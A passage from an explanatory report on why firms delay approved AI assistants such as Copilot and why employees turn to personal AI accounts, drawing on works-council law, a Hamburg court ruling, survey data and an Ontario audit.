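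In Germany, an employer may also have to negotiate an agreement with its works council, which employees elect to represent them, before switching Copilot on. Works councils have a legal right to help decide how an employer introduces technology that could monitor staff. Copilot could be used that way, because administrators can read employees' questions and Copilot's replies in its diagnostic logs, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. Clear limits on the use of logs could make it easier to reach an agreement. At the Norwegian university NTNU, only a few IT staff can open the logs, and NTNU's *Copilot* guidance says the university doesn't use them to check on individuals.

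The law can delay a tool that the firm controls without restricting the use of personal accounts. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council had no right to block employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see what employees typed, so it couldn't use the tool to monitor them.

These cases show that legal checks take time, but not how many firms they delay or for how long. Most come from public bodies, which publish their assessments, while private firms rarely do. A firm that doubts whether Copilot is worth $30 a month may also cite a privacy review because that reason for waiting is easier to defend, so privacy may cause less of the delay than firms report.

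### Personal accounts

Employees can use AI for work without waiting for their firm's legal department to approve it. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 373 US adults who used AI for work where they got it. Half used only a personal subscription or a free service, 33% used only a service from their employer, and 11% used both. About 61% (±5 percentage points) therefore used AI for work outside their employer's service at least some of the time.

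The true share may be higher, because Ipsos asked this only of people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), which analyses the same survey, shows that 76% of employed people with an employer's subscription were in this group, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own and 38% of those on free plans. The question therefore left out most free users, some of whom probably use AI for work occasionally. Epoch AI can't tell whether an employer subscription leads people to use AI more at work or heavy users ask their employer for one.

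The pattern is similar in other countries. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study in which 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. Such rules often address real risks. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

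The lack of an approved AI tool may be only part of the reason people use unapproved ones. They may also do so because the approved tool is worse. All 55,000 civil servants in the Canadian province of Ontario had Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website their employer had approved. Between April and August 2025, it accounted for 6% of their use of such websites, and other popular ones accounted for 94%, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

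This is better evidence than a survey because it comes from network monitoring rather than people's memories. It doesn't show why staff preferred other sites, and the ministry in charge had not analysed the reasons. Staff may have found ChatGPT better, been used to it from home, or not known that Copilot Chat was there. Only 3% had completed the province's AI course, which covers Copilot Chat. TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now* reports that Harmonic, a security company, also blames awkward log-ins for keeping people away from approved tools, but Harmonic has a commercial interest in the issue.

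Another likely reason is that Copilot Chat, unlike the paid version, can't search an employee's work files. Ontario's staff would have had to paste in or upload documents, as they would with ChatGPT. The approved tool therefore had no obvious advantage except security, which matters more to the employer than to an employee with a deadline.

A firm that hides too many files from a paid assistant risks losing control of them. If Copilot can't find the sales contracts, an employee may download a confidential one and upload it to a personal account on another AI site, even though the firm is paying for Copilot. Blocking other AI sites on work computers would make this harder, but employees could still use their phones. They have less reason to do so if the approved assistant can find the files they need.
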